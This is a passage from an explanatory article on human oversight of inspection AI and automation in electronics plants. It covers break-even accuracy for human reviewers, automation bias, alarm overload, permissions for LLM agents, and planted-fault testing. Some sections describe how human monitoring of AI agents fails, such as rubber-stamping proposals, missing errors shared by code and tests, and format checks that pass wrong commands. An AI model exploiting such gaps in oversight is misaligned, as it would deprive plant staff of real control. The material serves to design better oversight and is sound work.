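At Siemens, the model was right about 195 of the 200 boards, an accuracy of 97.5%. A typical worker with only the model's score corrected 4.3 of its five mistakes but introduced 12.7 new ones, which lowered accuracy to 93.3%. A typical worker with the heatmap corrected 4.8 and introduced 2.7, which raised accuracy to 98.6%.

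The two sides are equal when a = q/(q + 1 − p), which is the break-even accuracy. If the model is more accurate than that, the worker makes the result worse. Senoner and colleagues also tested people recruited online on the same boards, and radiologists on chest X-rays, so the same calculation can be done for six groups.

| Group | Correct advice followed (p) | Wrong advice overruled (q) | Break-even accuracy | Model's accuracy |
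|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score | 93.5% | 86.4% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Factory workers, heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Online participants, score | 92.9% | 65.8% | 90.3% | 97.5% |
| Online participants, heatmap | 95.2% | 79.1% | 94.3% | 97.5% |
| Radiologists, score | 72.4% | 57.7% | 67.6% | 90.0% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 73.9% | 90.0% |

Only the factory workers who saw heatmaps were more accurate than the model alone. The difference was about one percentage point, so a somewhat better model would have been more accurate on its own.

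Suppose the plant buys a model that is right 99.9% of the time, so it makes one mistake in 1,000 boards. Even an inspector who always catches that mistake would lower accuracy by wrongly overruling more than one of the other 999 decisions. The Siemens workers with heatmaps wrongly overruled 1.4% of correct advice. At that rate, they would correct about one mistake and introduce about 14.

Once workers learn how reliable a model is, they might follow its correct advice more often but also become less likely to notice its rare mistakes. Both p and q therefore need to be measured again for each new model.

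The rule counts every mistake equally, although a missed defect is usually worse than a rejected good board. For example, the model found five of the seven X-rays with lung lesions, while the radiologists found 6.3 on average. Those with heatmaps also suspected lesions in about ten of the 43 clear X-rays, compared with the model's three. They were less accurate overall than the model, but finding 1.3 more lesions is worth about seven more false alarms if a missed lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, which it probably is.

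A plant can make the same calculation with its own costs. An inspector who finds one more defect but rejects seven more good boards may be well worth having if a faulty board could start a fire in a customer's building, but perhaps not if the next station's electrical test of every board would catch the defect anyway. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that what sleep specialists added also depended on the measure used. With an AI model's help, they typically did not beat the model at marking individual events, but they often beat it on the counts that matter for diagnosis.

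### Limits of the Siemens result

q is the least reliable number in the calculation, because the model was wrong on only five images. It missed two defects and wrongly flagged three good boards. The difference between overruling 86.4% and 96.9% of wrong advice is therefore about half a board per worker. All the workers saw the same five mistakes, so adding workers would not have enlarged the sample of mistakes. If the two missed defects had been hairline cracks instead of faults a worker could see in a few seconds, q might have been much lower.

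Exclusions also affected the result. The researchers excluded six workers who ran out of time, five of them in the group with only the score. They also excluded one worker who had approved every board and one in the heatmap group who had done far worse than the others. If that last worker is included, the improvement in defect detection falls from 11.0 to 8.6 percentage points and is no longer statistically significant. The improvement in balanced accuracy falls to 6.3 points but remains significant.

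No group at Siemens worked without AI, so the experiment there can't show whether the score alone helped or harmed these workers. The online experiment included a group without AI, which reached a balanced accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 81.4% for the group given the score and 87.6% for the group given the heatmap. Even the score therefore helped the novices in the online experiment, though all three groups did worse than the model alone. Experienced inspectors would probably do better than 72.4% without help, which leaves less room for improvement.

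The experiment also differed from ordinary production in that 14% of the boards were defective, far more than inspectors normally see. Defects may be easier to overlook when they are rare. The workers judged pictures, so they could not tilt a board under a lamp, and they worked for little more than half an hour.

Siemens funded one of the researchers, and another lists EthonAI, a company that sells AI for inspection, as his present address. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published their code, which makes selective reporting less likely. An independent replication with several hundred model errors would be more valuable than another analysis of the same five.

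### Whether explanations help in general

A person and an AI system working together usually don't do better than the better of the two working alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results, mostly with traditional AI rather than systems that generate text or images. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

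The same researchers now run an update in which AI agents find and analyse new studies of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a gain of 0.53 over people alone, based on 420 papers, and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The older analysis is closer to factory inspection, since the update excludes simple predictive models. In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the work into different subtasks was associated with better results on both measures. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that these associations may come from other differences between the experiments.

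Several recent experiments found no benefit from explanations. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people classified 78.0% of items correctly without help, 79.0% when they saw an AI's decision and 79.6% when they also got an explanation. Neither increase was significant. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured accuracy after participants saw the AI's prediction and again after they saw an explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was correct. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

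Persuasive explanations of an AI's prediction may be worse than no explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with persuasive ones.

AI assistance has worked better when it lets people check the answer themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested AI assistance for people who judged whether statements were factually correct. Showing them search results and selected evidence significantly raised their accuracy, to 73.3%. Versions that added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence did not significantly help.

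This difference may explain the Siemens result. An inspector can look at the component under the red patch, compare it with the picture of a sound board and decide whether it is defective. The heatmap serves more to point the inspector to evidence than to explain the model's reasoning. On an X-ray, a marked shadow may remain ambiguous even after long study. The radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of wrong advice, compared with 57.7% for those without.

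### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Marking a supposed defect can also lead people away from a real one. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. In the second experiment, 30 participants had five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a fractured one. They first read whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers invented the AI's answers and placed the boxes by hand so that they could test each kind of mistake separately.

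| What the simulated AI did | Participants' errors without boxes | Participants' errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a faulty mould, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Flagged a faulty mould, box elsewhere | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Passed a faulty mould, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Flagged a sound mould, box on an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Passed a sound mould, no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were significant. A correct box nearly eliminated errors, while a misplaced one nearly doubled them, even though the AI had correctly labelled the mould as faulty for participants.

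Eye tracking showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 74.9% without a box. Many apparently checked the marked bar, found it intact and decided that the whole mould was sound.

Across all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correct boxes were far more common than misplaced ones. If the five situations are weighted equally, the error rate is about 23% with or without boxes. A plant therefore can't tell whether boxes will help until it knows how often they are in the right place.

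On faulty moulds that the AI had flagged, a correctly placed box prevented about 31 errors per 100 and a misplaced box added about 25. If people always reacted this way, the boxes would help on balance unless more than half of them were misplaced. But if the box is always misplaced for one kind of defect, such as a crack whose reflection is brighter than the crack itself, inspectors will miss that defect more often even while their overall results improve. The plant should therefore check box placement separately for each kind of defect.

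The participants came from a university's pool of volunteers, and real inspectors might learn to distrust a box that had misled them. But Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, also found that flawed explanations changed how much 136 participants relied on an AI and how well the participants and the AI performed together.

### Automation bias and social loafing

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem it failed to flag, because one relies on the machine. This bias lowers q in the break-even rule. The Siemens workers showed little of it, and most of their mistakes came from rejecting correct advice.

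Other professionals have followed wrong advice much more readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

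The two experiments differ in how easily people could check the advice. A Siemens worker could compare a doubtful component with a picture of the correct one, while a radiologist had to choose a risk category for a mammogram without such a reference. Judging whether a solder joint is slightly too dull is more like the radiologist's task than looking for a missing capacitor is.

Motivation and expertise may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while all four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias comes from participants with no reason to check carefully. This explanation should not be relied on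 too heavily, because the participants in the mammogram experiment showed the bias even though they were experts doing a familiar task.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions. Their attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptical participants found more errors and were more accurate overall. But making inspectors more sceptical may not help a plant, because with a very accurate model, even a small increase in wrongly overruled advice can cancel the benefit of catching more errors.

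Working with a machine may also reduce attention in a way that supervisors cannot see. Psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked for this effect by asking 42 students to find scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others received pictures on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects, though the researchers had prepared the marks.

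The pictures were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where participants looked and for how long. In the first three quarters of the experiment, the robot appeared to mark every defect. In the last quarter, it left five defects unmarked. Participants who worked with the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

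The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of each board they uncovered or how long they searched, and both said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the group with the robot looked at the defects without noticing them. If so, a manager who monitors inspection time, or even eye movements, could miss the problem.

The evidence for loafing is modest. The difference is less than one defect per person, and the reported test statistic would fall just short of the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. Participants with the robot may also have found fewer defects because unmarked ones had been so rare, not because they had a partner. They had seen 240 boards without a single unmarked defect, so they had good reason to expect none, whereas participants who worked alone had been finding defects themselves throughout the experiment.

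Either explanation is a problem for plants with good models. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of double inspection by people, notes that earlier experiments did not find loafing when the first inspector was only moderately reliable. Some people worked harder to make up for a poor partner. If inspectors respond to AI models in the same way, they will be less attentive when the model is excellent than when it is mediocre.

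### Reviewing only the flagged boards

To save time, many plants have people examine only the items that the machine has flagged. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes human-in-the-loop inspection as specialists reviewing and correcting automated decisions, focusing on the cases where their judgement is most useful. Checking only flagged items reduces false alarms, but inspectors cannot catch a defect that the model has passed.

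Suppose 1,000 boards include 20 defective ones, and the model catches 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the good boards. It flags 18 defective boards and 49 good ones. The other 933 boards go straight to the next station. If the inspector reviews the 67 flagged boards perfectly, he saves the 49 good ones from rejection, but the two defective boards the model missed still get through.

When the inspector checks only the boards the model flags, the combined detection rate is the model's rate multiplied by the inspector's rate on flagged boards. The combined rate is therefore at most the model's 90%, and it falls to 81% if the inspector approves one in ten of the flagged defects.

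The table compares this arrangement with two others. At the higher cutoff, the model is assumed to catch 95% of defects and flag 20% of good boards. In the last row, the inspector makes no mistakes on flagged boards and finds two thirds of the unflagged defects, about the same share as the students who worked with the robot found.

| Arrangement | Boards examined by a person | Time at 5 seconds each | Defective boards that get through |
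|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | 0 | 0 min | 2 |
| Perfect review of flagged boards | 67 | 6 min | 2 |
| Review that approves one flagged defect in ten | 67 | 6 min | 3.8 |
| Higher cutoff, perfect review of flagged boards | 215 | 18 min | 1 |
| Review of every board | 1,000 | 83 min | 0.7 |

A higher cutoff catches half of the missed defects and adds 12 minutes of work. Reviewing every board catches slightly more but takes more than four times as long, and the inspector would probably reject some good boards. For most plants the higher cutoff is the better first step, provided the model gives the missed boards somewhat low scores. It does not help with defects that the model scores as entirely normal.

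A higher cutoff also raises the share of flagged boards that are good, from 73% to 91% in the example. According to Siemens' *When automated processes actually slow down production*, up to 95% of the alarms from conventional optical inspection machines are false, and the resulting alarm fatigue leads inspectors to make more mistakes. Siemens sells software to reduce false alarms, so its figure probably describes a bad case. But an inspector who has just approved 19 good boards in a row may well approve the twentieth without looking closely.

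Siemens' remedy, described in *AOI False Call Reduction*, is a second AI model that re-evaluates the alarms in place of the operator. This can spare people a tedious job, but the second model, like a human reviewer, examines only what the first machine flagged. It therefore cannot find defects the first machine missed, and it can also dismiss a true alarm.

The missed defects also stay out of the plant's records. If engineers retrain the model on the inspector's corrections, it learns from its false alarms but not from the defects it passed. To find those, somebody has to inspect some of the boards that the model approved. In the example, only about one in five random samples of 100 approved boards would contain a missed defect, so estimating the miss rate would take weeks. Adding boards with known faults to the line gives an estimate sooner, but only for kinds of defect that the engineers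 already know about.

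## Supervising automation: noticing a fault and stopping it in time

The inspector gets a picture and a score for every board, so he always knows when he has a decision to make. The supervisor of the self-adjusting paste printer gets no prompt because the line runs by itself, so he has to notice any fault himself and stop it before it does much damage.

### Six steps from fault to stop

A supervisor can intervene successfully only if the fault becomes visible, the supervisor notices it, understands it, has the authority to act and does so, and the machine responds. The intervention also fails if any of these steps takes too long.

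Automation that compensates for a fault also hides it. Suppose paste dries in the holes of the stencil, the metal sheet through which the printer presses the paste. The deposits would normally shrink, but the software keeps them at the right size by raising the pressure. If the supervisor's screen shows only the size of the deposits, he sees nothing unusual until the pressure reaches its maximum and the software can no longer compensate. The screen should therefore also show the pressure, because a steady rise would reveal the blockage much earlier.

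The operator can miss a visible fault because he is busy with another line, or because the warning looks like twenty earlier false alarms. He may notice that the solder paste deposits are too small but blame a bad batch of paste, and spend several minutes changing it while the stencil stays blocked. He may know exactly what is wrong but need permission from a shift manager who is in a meeting. The stop control may be three menus deep or at the far end of the line.

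The machine can also respond slowly or in the wrong way. If the whole line stops at once, the boards in the soldering oven may overheat, so it may be better to stop feeding in new boards and let the oven empty. Engineers have to decide in advance which state is safe, as they do with a walking robot.

### Two time budgets

Whether a person can supervise a machine depends on how long these steps take and how much time the fault allows. The table compares two cases, with assumed times for the human steps.

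In one case, a worker half a metre from a robot arm walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second while it moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The gap closes at 2.6 metres per second, so they meet in 0.19 seconds. In the other case, the printer's pressure has reached its maximum and the deposits shrink by two percentage points a minute. An alarm sounds when they are 10% below target, and they go out of tolerance at 20% below target, after ten minutes.

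| Step | Supervisor watching the robot arm | Supervisor of the paste printer |
|---|---|---|
| Fault becomes visible | at once | 5 min |
| He notices | 0.5 s | 1 min |
| He understands | 0.5 s | 2 min |
| He has authority | at once | at once |
| He acts | 1 s | 15 s |
| Machine responds | 0.4 s | 30 s |
| **Time needed** | **2.4 s** | **8 min 45 s** |
| **Time available** | **0.2 s** | **10 min** |

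No supervisor could protect the worker beside the robot arm, because the arm takes twice the available time to react and stop even if the supervisor presses the stop button the instant the danger appears. Adding the supervisor's two seconds to the reaction time in the separation formula would raise the required distance from about 1.1 metres to 6.3 metres, more than any shared bench allows.

A person can supervise the printer, but he has only 75 seconds to spare. If he needs the shift manager's permission to stop the line and gets it after three minutes, the line stops 1 minute and 45 seconds too late. At one board every 15 seconds, that means seven bad boards. Letting him stop the line himself would save more time than teaching him to read the screen twice as fast.

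### Why an emergency stop does not replace a guard

An emergency stop button works only after a person notices the danger and presses it. For this reason, ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, classes the button as a complementary measure, which designers may not use in place of guards or other safety functions. A light curtain stops a robot arm before it reaches the worker, but people usually press the button after the danger is obvious, and often after the injury has begun.

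The emergency stop button also works only if somebody is there to press it, and in the 1979 car plant death nobody found the victim for half an hour. A worker with one hand caught in the gripper may be unable to reach the button with the other. Cutting the power may not free her, because the brakes lock the robot's arm in place, so the plant also needs a way to move the arm without power.

The stop button is still worth having because a person can react to dangers that no engineer listed. A scanner at floor height doesn't respond to smoke from a motor or to a heat sink working loose from the gripper. A colleague who sees either can stop the cell and limit the harm.

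### Why supervisors stop noticing

The printer's time budget allowed the supervisor a minute to notice the alarm. He may do so on a quiet Monday morning, but probably less reliably towards the end of a night shift. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. The longer they watch, the worse they get at detecting rare, unpredictable signals, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

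Complacency is a different problem, since it can affect someone who is wide awake. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. How often they should check depends on the process. If a fault takes ten minutes to spoil boards, checking every two minutes is plenty, but every 15 minutes is too little.

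Reliable machines encourage complacency. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. A plant therefore can't restore full attention by keeping a less reliable system.

Infrequent checks are partly a sensible response to experience. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering* notes that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. Over a 40-year career of about 70,000 working hours, more than 99% of these people would never see such a failure. Infrequent checks do more harm with a printer that fails once a month.

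Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. A poster about staying alert is therefore unlikely to help, and a second supervisor may help less than managers expect.

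These findings make it hard to decide how much work to give the operator. Looking after four lines and the shift report draws his attention away from the printer, but his vigilance declines if he does nothing except watch it. A plausible compromise is to turn part of the watching into a task, such as measuring a few deposits by hand every half hour and comparing them with the screen. This gives him a reason to look and may also reveal a faulty instrument.

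People who understand an automated system better may monitor it less closely. *Understanding Is Key* reports a field study of railway signallers who supervised automation in their normal work. Those who understood the system better and had more faith in it were more content to let it run unmonitored, and they intervened less often. Signallers' understanding of the system distinguished frequent from infrequent interveners better than their view of its reliability did. Those who intervened less may have learned when the automation needed no help, or they may have become complacent. Observing normal operation can't show which, because the difference matters mainly when the automation fails.

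### More automation and worse recovery

A person who does less while the machine works may be less prepared when it fails. Researchers study this by comparing degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more within one of the four stages of a task, or when it takes over a later stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses the example of alarms, where a general alarm has a low degree of automation, one that identifies the situation has a higher degree, and one that also recommends a response has the highest of the three. At the printer, these would be a red light, the message "stencil blocked", and the message "stop and clean the stencil".

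Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
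| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness is knowing what state a process is in, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. The researchers call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

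The pattern was strongest in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. This supports keeping the supervisor involved in choosing what to do, but the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure manual performance after the failure. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students, and the analysis counted only whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a factory.

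*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators carried out tests on the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and in some tests a valve failed to close. More support did not worsen their response to the failed valve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

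Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not test their model. The valve failed, but the support system kept working, so the operators never had to manage without it or recognise bad advice. The experimenters did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after a failure. They assessed situation awareness by asking which readings mattered, but a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. The operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the pattern that the model predicts.

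The objection about the valve is convincing. An assistant that keeps working should help people deal with a fault in the plant, so the simulator result does not show what happens when the assistant itself is wrong. The result is still useful because factories have both plant faults and assistant errors. If the stencil blocks and the software correctly identifies the blockage, more support will probably speed up the repair. If the measuring instrument drifts, the software adjusts the pressure in the wrong direction, and a supervisor who has left every adjustment to it may take longer to recover. Wickens and colleagues accept that their analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, where they say the question remains open.

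A possible remedy is to show what the automation is doing and why. Slides hosted by NASA argue that such transparency supports situation awareness and could reduce the effect of a failure while keeping the benefits of automation. The idea is promising, but a pressure graph helps only if the supervisor looks at it, and the railway study suggests that people who understand a system may check it less.

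### Alarm overload

Alarms spare the supervisor from watching continuously, but too many can overwhelm them. The alarm-management standards for process plants, IEC 62682 and the American ISA-18.2, suggest an average of about six alarms an hour for each operator and treat about 12 as the most one person can manage. More than ten alarms within ten minutes count as an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one.

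A single fault can set off many alarms. If the paste printer stops, the next 12 stations run out of boards and may each raise an alarm within a few minutes. If each alarm takes two minutes to understand, the supervisor would need 24 minutes for all 12, although only the printer needs attention. Software can hide the alarms that follow from the first, but it might also hide a separate fault at one of the 12 stations. A safer design groups the later alarms under the printer's alarm and keeps them available to the supervisor.

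Alarms that sound too easily are the other main source of overload. Suppose the size of the deposits normally varies from board to board with a standard deviation of three percentage points. An alarm set at 10% below target then gives a false alarm about once in 2,300 boards, or once in ten hours. If the plant sets it to 6% to gain two minutes, it gives a false alarm about once in 44 boards, or five to six times an hour, which is nearly the whole hourly allowance.

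The plant can keep most of the gain by averaging the measurements from the last four boards. If the boards vary independently, averaging halves the standard deviation, so the 6% alarm goes off falsely less than once in 100 hours and is delayed by only about 20 seconds. This works for a slow drift, but a sudden fault needs its own alarm, because averaging the first bad board with three good ones makes the fault look smaller.

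Alarm counts measure the load on supervisors but not how well they handle it. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) therefore looked at whether data on control-room operators' behaviour could predict correct responses to alarms. A plant can check more directly by recording which alarms led to an action. If a supervisor has acknowledged an alarm 200 times without ever acting on it, engineers should change or remove it.

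### AI agents that recommend or make changes

The printer's software adjusts one setting by a fixed rule. Developers now also use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, to plan production, diagnose faults and control machines. When such a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, developers call the system an AI agent.

Most published systems are still at an early stage. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on agents built on language models and similar AI. Three quarters described prototypes or early validation, and only eight (9.1%) had evidence oriented towards deployment. The most common purposes were helping users, monitoring and improving processes, while planning and scheduling were less prominent. The most often mentioned limitations were poor generalisation, false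 or unstable output, scarce data and slow responses. Slow responses are harmless when a fault takes ten minutes to spoil boards, but they rule out using such an agent to stop a robot arm near a person. Companies may be further ahead, because publications lag behind practice.

Siemens announced in October 2026 that an AI agent now supports production planning at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. When new orders arrive, the agent generates several production plans and shows planners how each would affect the plant's performance measures. A digital twin, a computer simulation of the whole factory, checks the plans before anyone uses them. Offering several plans instead of one leaves more of the decision to the planner, an approach the lumberjack findings support.

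The digital twin can catch only the mistakes that it models. If the stock records list capacitors that are no longer on the shelf, and both the agent and the twin use those records, the same error will affect both, and a plan that the plant can't carry out will pass the twin's check. The human planner adds most by checking what neither system has data on, such as a machine that has sounded odd since morning.

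Other developers let the agent design the control system itself. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) covers plants that process long, continuous sheets of material. A language model proposes how to control the machine, every change must pass a simulation before it is applied, and people retain oversight. Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering* describes an agent that writes code for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run machines. It also writes test routines and fixes some of its own errors, so engineers review code instead of writing it from scratch. In November 2026, Siemens extended the agent to control systems for chemical and pharmaceutical plants.

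Like any other supervisor, an engineer who reviews such code has the difficult task of finding rare errors in work that is usually good. If the agent misinterprets a requirement, the code and its test may both contain the same mistake. For example, the agent may write code that stops the conveyor only in automatic mode and then test only that mode. The engineer should therefore write at least some of the tests from the original requirement, without looking at the agent's version.

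In research settings, agents also act directly. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes agents that compare the expected state of a factory with its actual state, work out what failed and reroute production without a pre-programmed procedure. The agents can use only the skills each module offers, so engineers can easily limit what they do. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents send commands through a digital twin in a prescribed format. A format check would reject a garbled command but accept a correctly formatted one that specifies the wrong pressure.

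*From Detection to Action* (2026) mentions an earlier system in which a language model ran a building's heating and ventilation. At each step, the model received the goal, some past examples and the current sensor readings, and replied with a thermostat or fan setting. A building warms up slowly, so a person has time to notice a poor choice. A chemical reactor may change too quickly for that. *OperAItor* (2026) warns that an agent's action may not suit the current state of the plant or may violate its operating limits. It presents a simulated plant with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions, in which software checks the agent's proposed actions. This arrangement resembles the separate safety layer around a robot arm.

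A sensible division of permissions follows from how much harm a wrong change can do before somebody notices it.

| Change | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Printer pressure, within a range that engineers have tested | Make the change and record it |
| Moving an order to another line | Propose it; a simulation checks it and a planner approves it |
| New control code | Write it; an engineer tests and loads it |
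| Robot speed limits and protective stops | Nothing; the agent has no access |

An approval process also needs a rule for when nobody responds. If plans require the planner's approval, an unreviewed plan remains a proposal, even when the order is urgent.

The number of approvals must fit the time available. If an agent proposes 60 changes an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the planner needs two hours to check each hour's proposals. She will either approve many changes unread or hold up the line. The plant can let the agent make small changes without approval, combine related changes into a single plan, or cap how many the agent may propose.

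Measured results are still scarce. Siemens reports savings of up to 20% from agent-based planning at Erlangen, but this is the company's upper figure, not an average, and it does not show how often planners rejected a bad plan. *A Human-Centered AI Task Management System for Cognitive Load Reduction* (Rahman, Billah and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which ten people with industrial experience used a prototype assistant for plant managers. They completed 93% of their tasks with an error rate of 6%, and rated mental demand at 1.8 out of 10. Nobody did the same tasks without the assistant, so these figures cannot show that it helped. Participants said it took less mental effort than their usual tools, but they were comparing from memory a short trial with years of real work. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated setting and small sample limit the findings, and they recommend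 longer studies in working plants.

### Testing whether a person catches faults

Planted faults can test other workers as well as inspectors. Engineers can show a supervisor a simulated drift on the display, or add a flawed plan to the agent's proposals to test a planner. A test should never create a real danger, and somebody has to be ready to remove every planted faulty board that an inspector misses.

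Suppose the plant wants to claim that the inspector catches at least 95% of defective boards, and he has caught every planted one so far. If his true rate were only 95%, the chance of catching *n* in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the plant needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

He therefore has to catch 59 planted faults without a miss, because the chance is still 5.1% with 58 and falls to 4.8% with 59. If he misses one, the plant needs 93 planted faults in total to make the same claim, and if he misses two, it needs 124. To claim 99% detection, it needs 299 without a miss. Catching ten out of ten supports a claim of only about 74% detection.

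The calculation assumes that every planted fault is equally hard to catch. If only six of the 59 are hairline cracks and the inspector finds all six, the plant can claim no more than 61% detection for cracks. To claim 95%, it needs a separate set of 59 for each kind of fault, starting with the faults that would do the most harm. Results from one inspector on the day shift also do not cover a colleague on the night shift.

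The planted faults also have to be about as rare as faults in real production, because people find more when they expect more. Suppose one board in 300 is defective and a board arrives every 15 seconds. Planting 59 faults at that rate takes 17,700 boards, or just over nine eight-hour shifts. If the plant put all 59 into one shift, about one board in 33 would be defective, and the inspector would soon notice that faults were unusually common. The longer test also includes the last hour of a shift, when vigilance is probably at its lowest.

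Workers should know that the plant introduces faults on purpose, but not when. If managers use the test results to punish individuals, people will look for signs of a test instead of defects. The plant should also repeat the test, because a worker's performance in the first week with an AI aid does not reliably predict performance in the sixth month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is specifically about experiments in which people use an aid repeatedly.

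Between tests, it helps to record when operators override the AI. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a plan to log every command that operators give at a detector at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and compare it with what the AI recommended. The plan also includes measuring how long operators take to diagnose a problem. A factory could add the reason for each override and what happened afterwards.

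The number of overrides means little without the outcomes. If a planner has never overruled the agent, the agent may be excellent or she may be approving everything unread. Her review time can help distinguish the two, since nobody can check a two-page production plan in three seconds. The outcomes show whether her overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce, as the break-even rule requires. But the log does not include faults that both she and the agent missed, so the factory still needs planted faults to find those.

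### Production pressure and the right to stop the line

A supervisor may pass such a test and still hesitate on an ordinary day, because stopping the line costs money and he may be wrong. Suppose a ten-minute stop costs the plant €400 in lost profit, from 40 boards at €10 each. If the fault is real and he waits, the next station finds it 20 minutes later. By then the line has spoiled 80 boards at €20 each, or €1,600, and still has to stop, so the total cost is €2,000. Stopping at once is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of a real fault is above 400 ÷ 2,000, or one in five.

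At that threshold, four out of five stops turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who criticises the supervisor for each of them teaches him to wait until he is sure, which by these figures is far too late. The production records make this worse because they show the 40 boards lost to an unnecessary stop, but not the 80 saved by stopping in time. Managers should therefore judge his stops by what he could see when he pressed the button.

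On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the work station, then stops if they haven't solved the problem. Asking for help is easy and most pulls don't interrupt production, but the line stops unless somebody decides it can continue. At the paste printer, a similar button could stop the feed of new boards while the supervisor and a technician look at the stencil.

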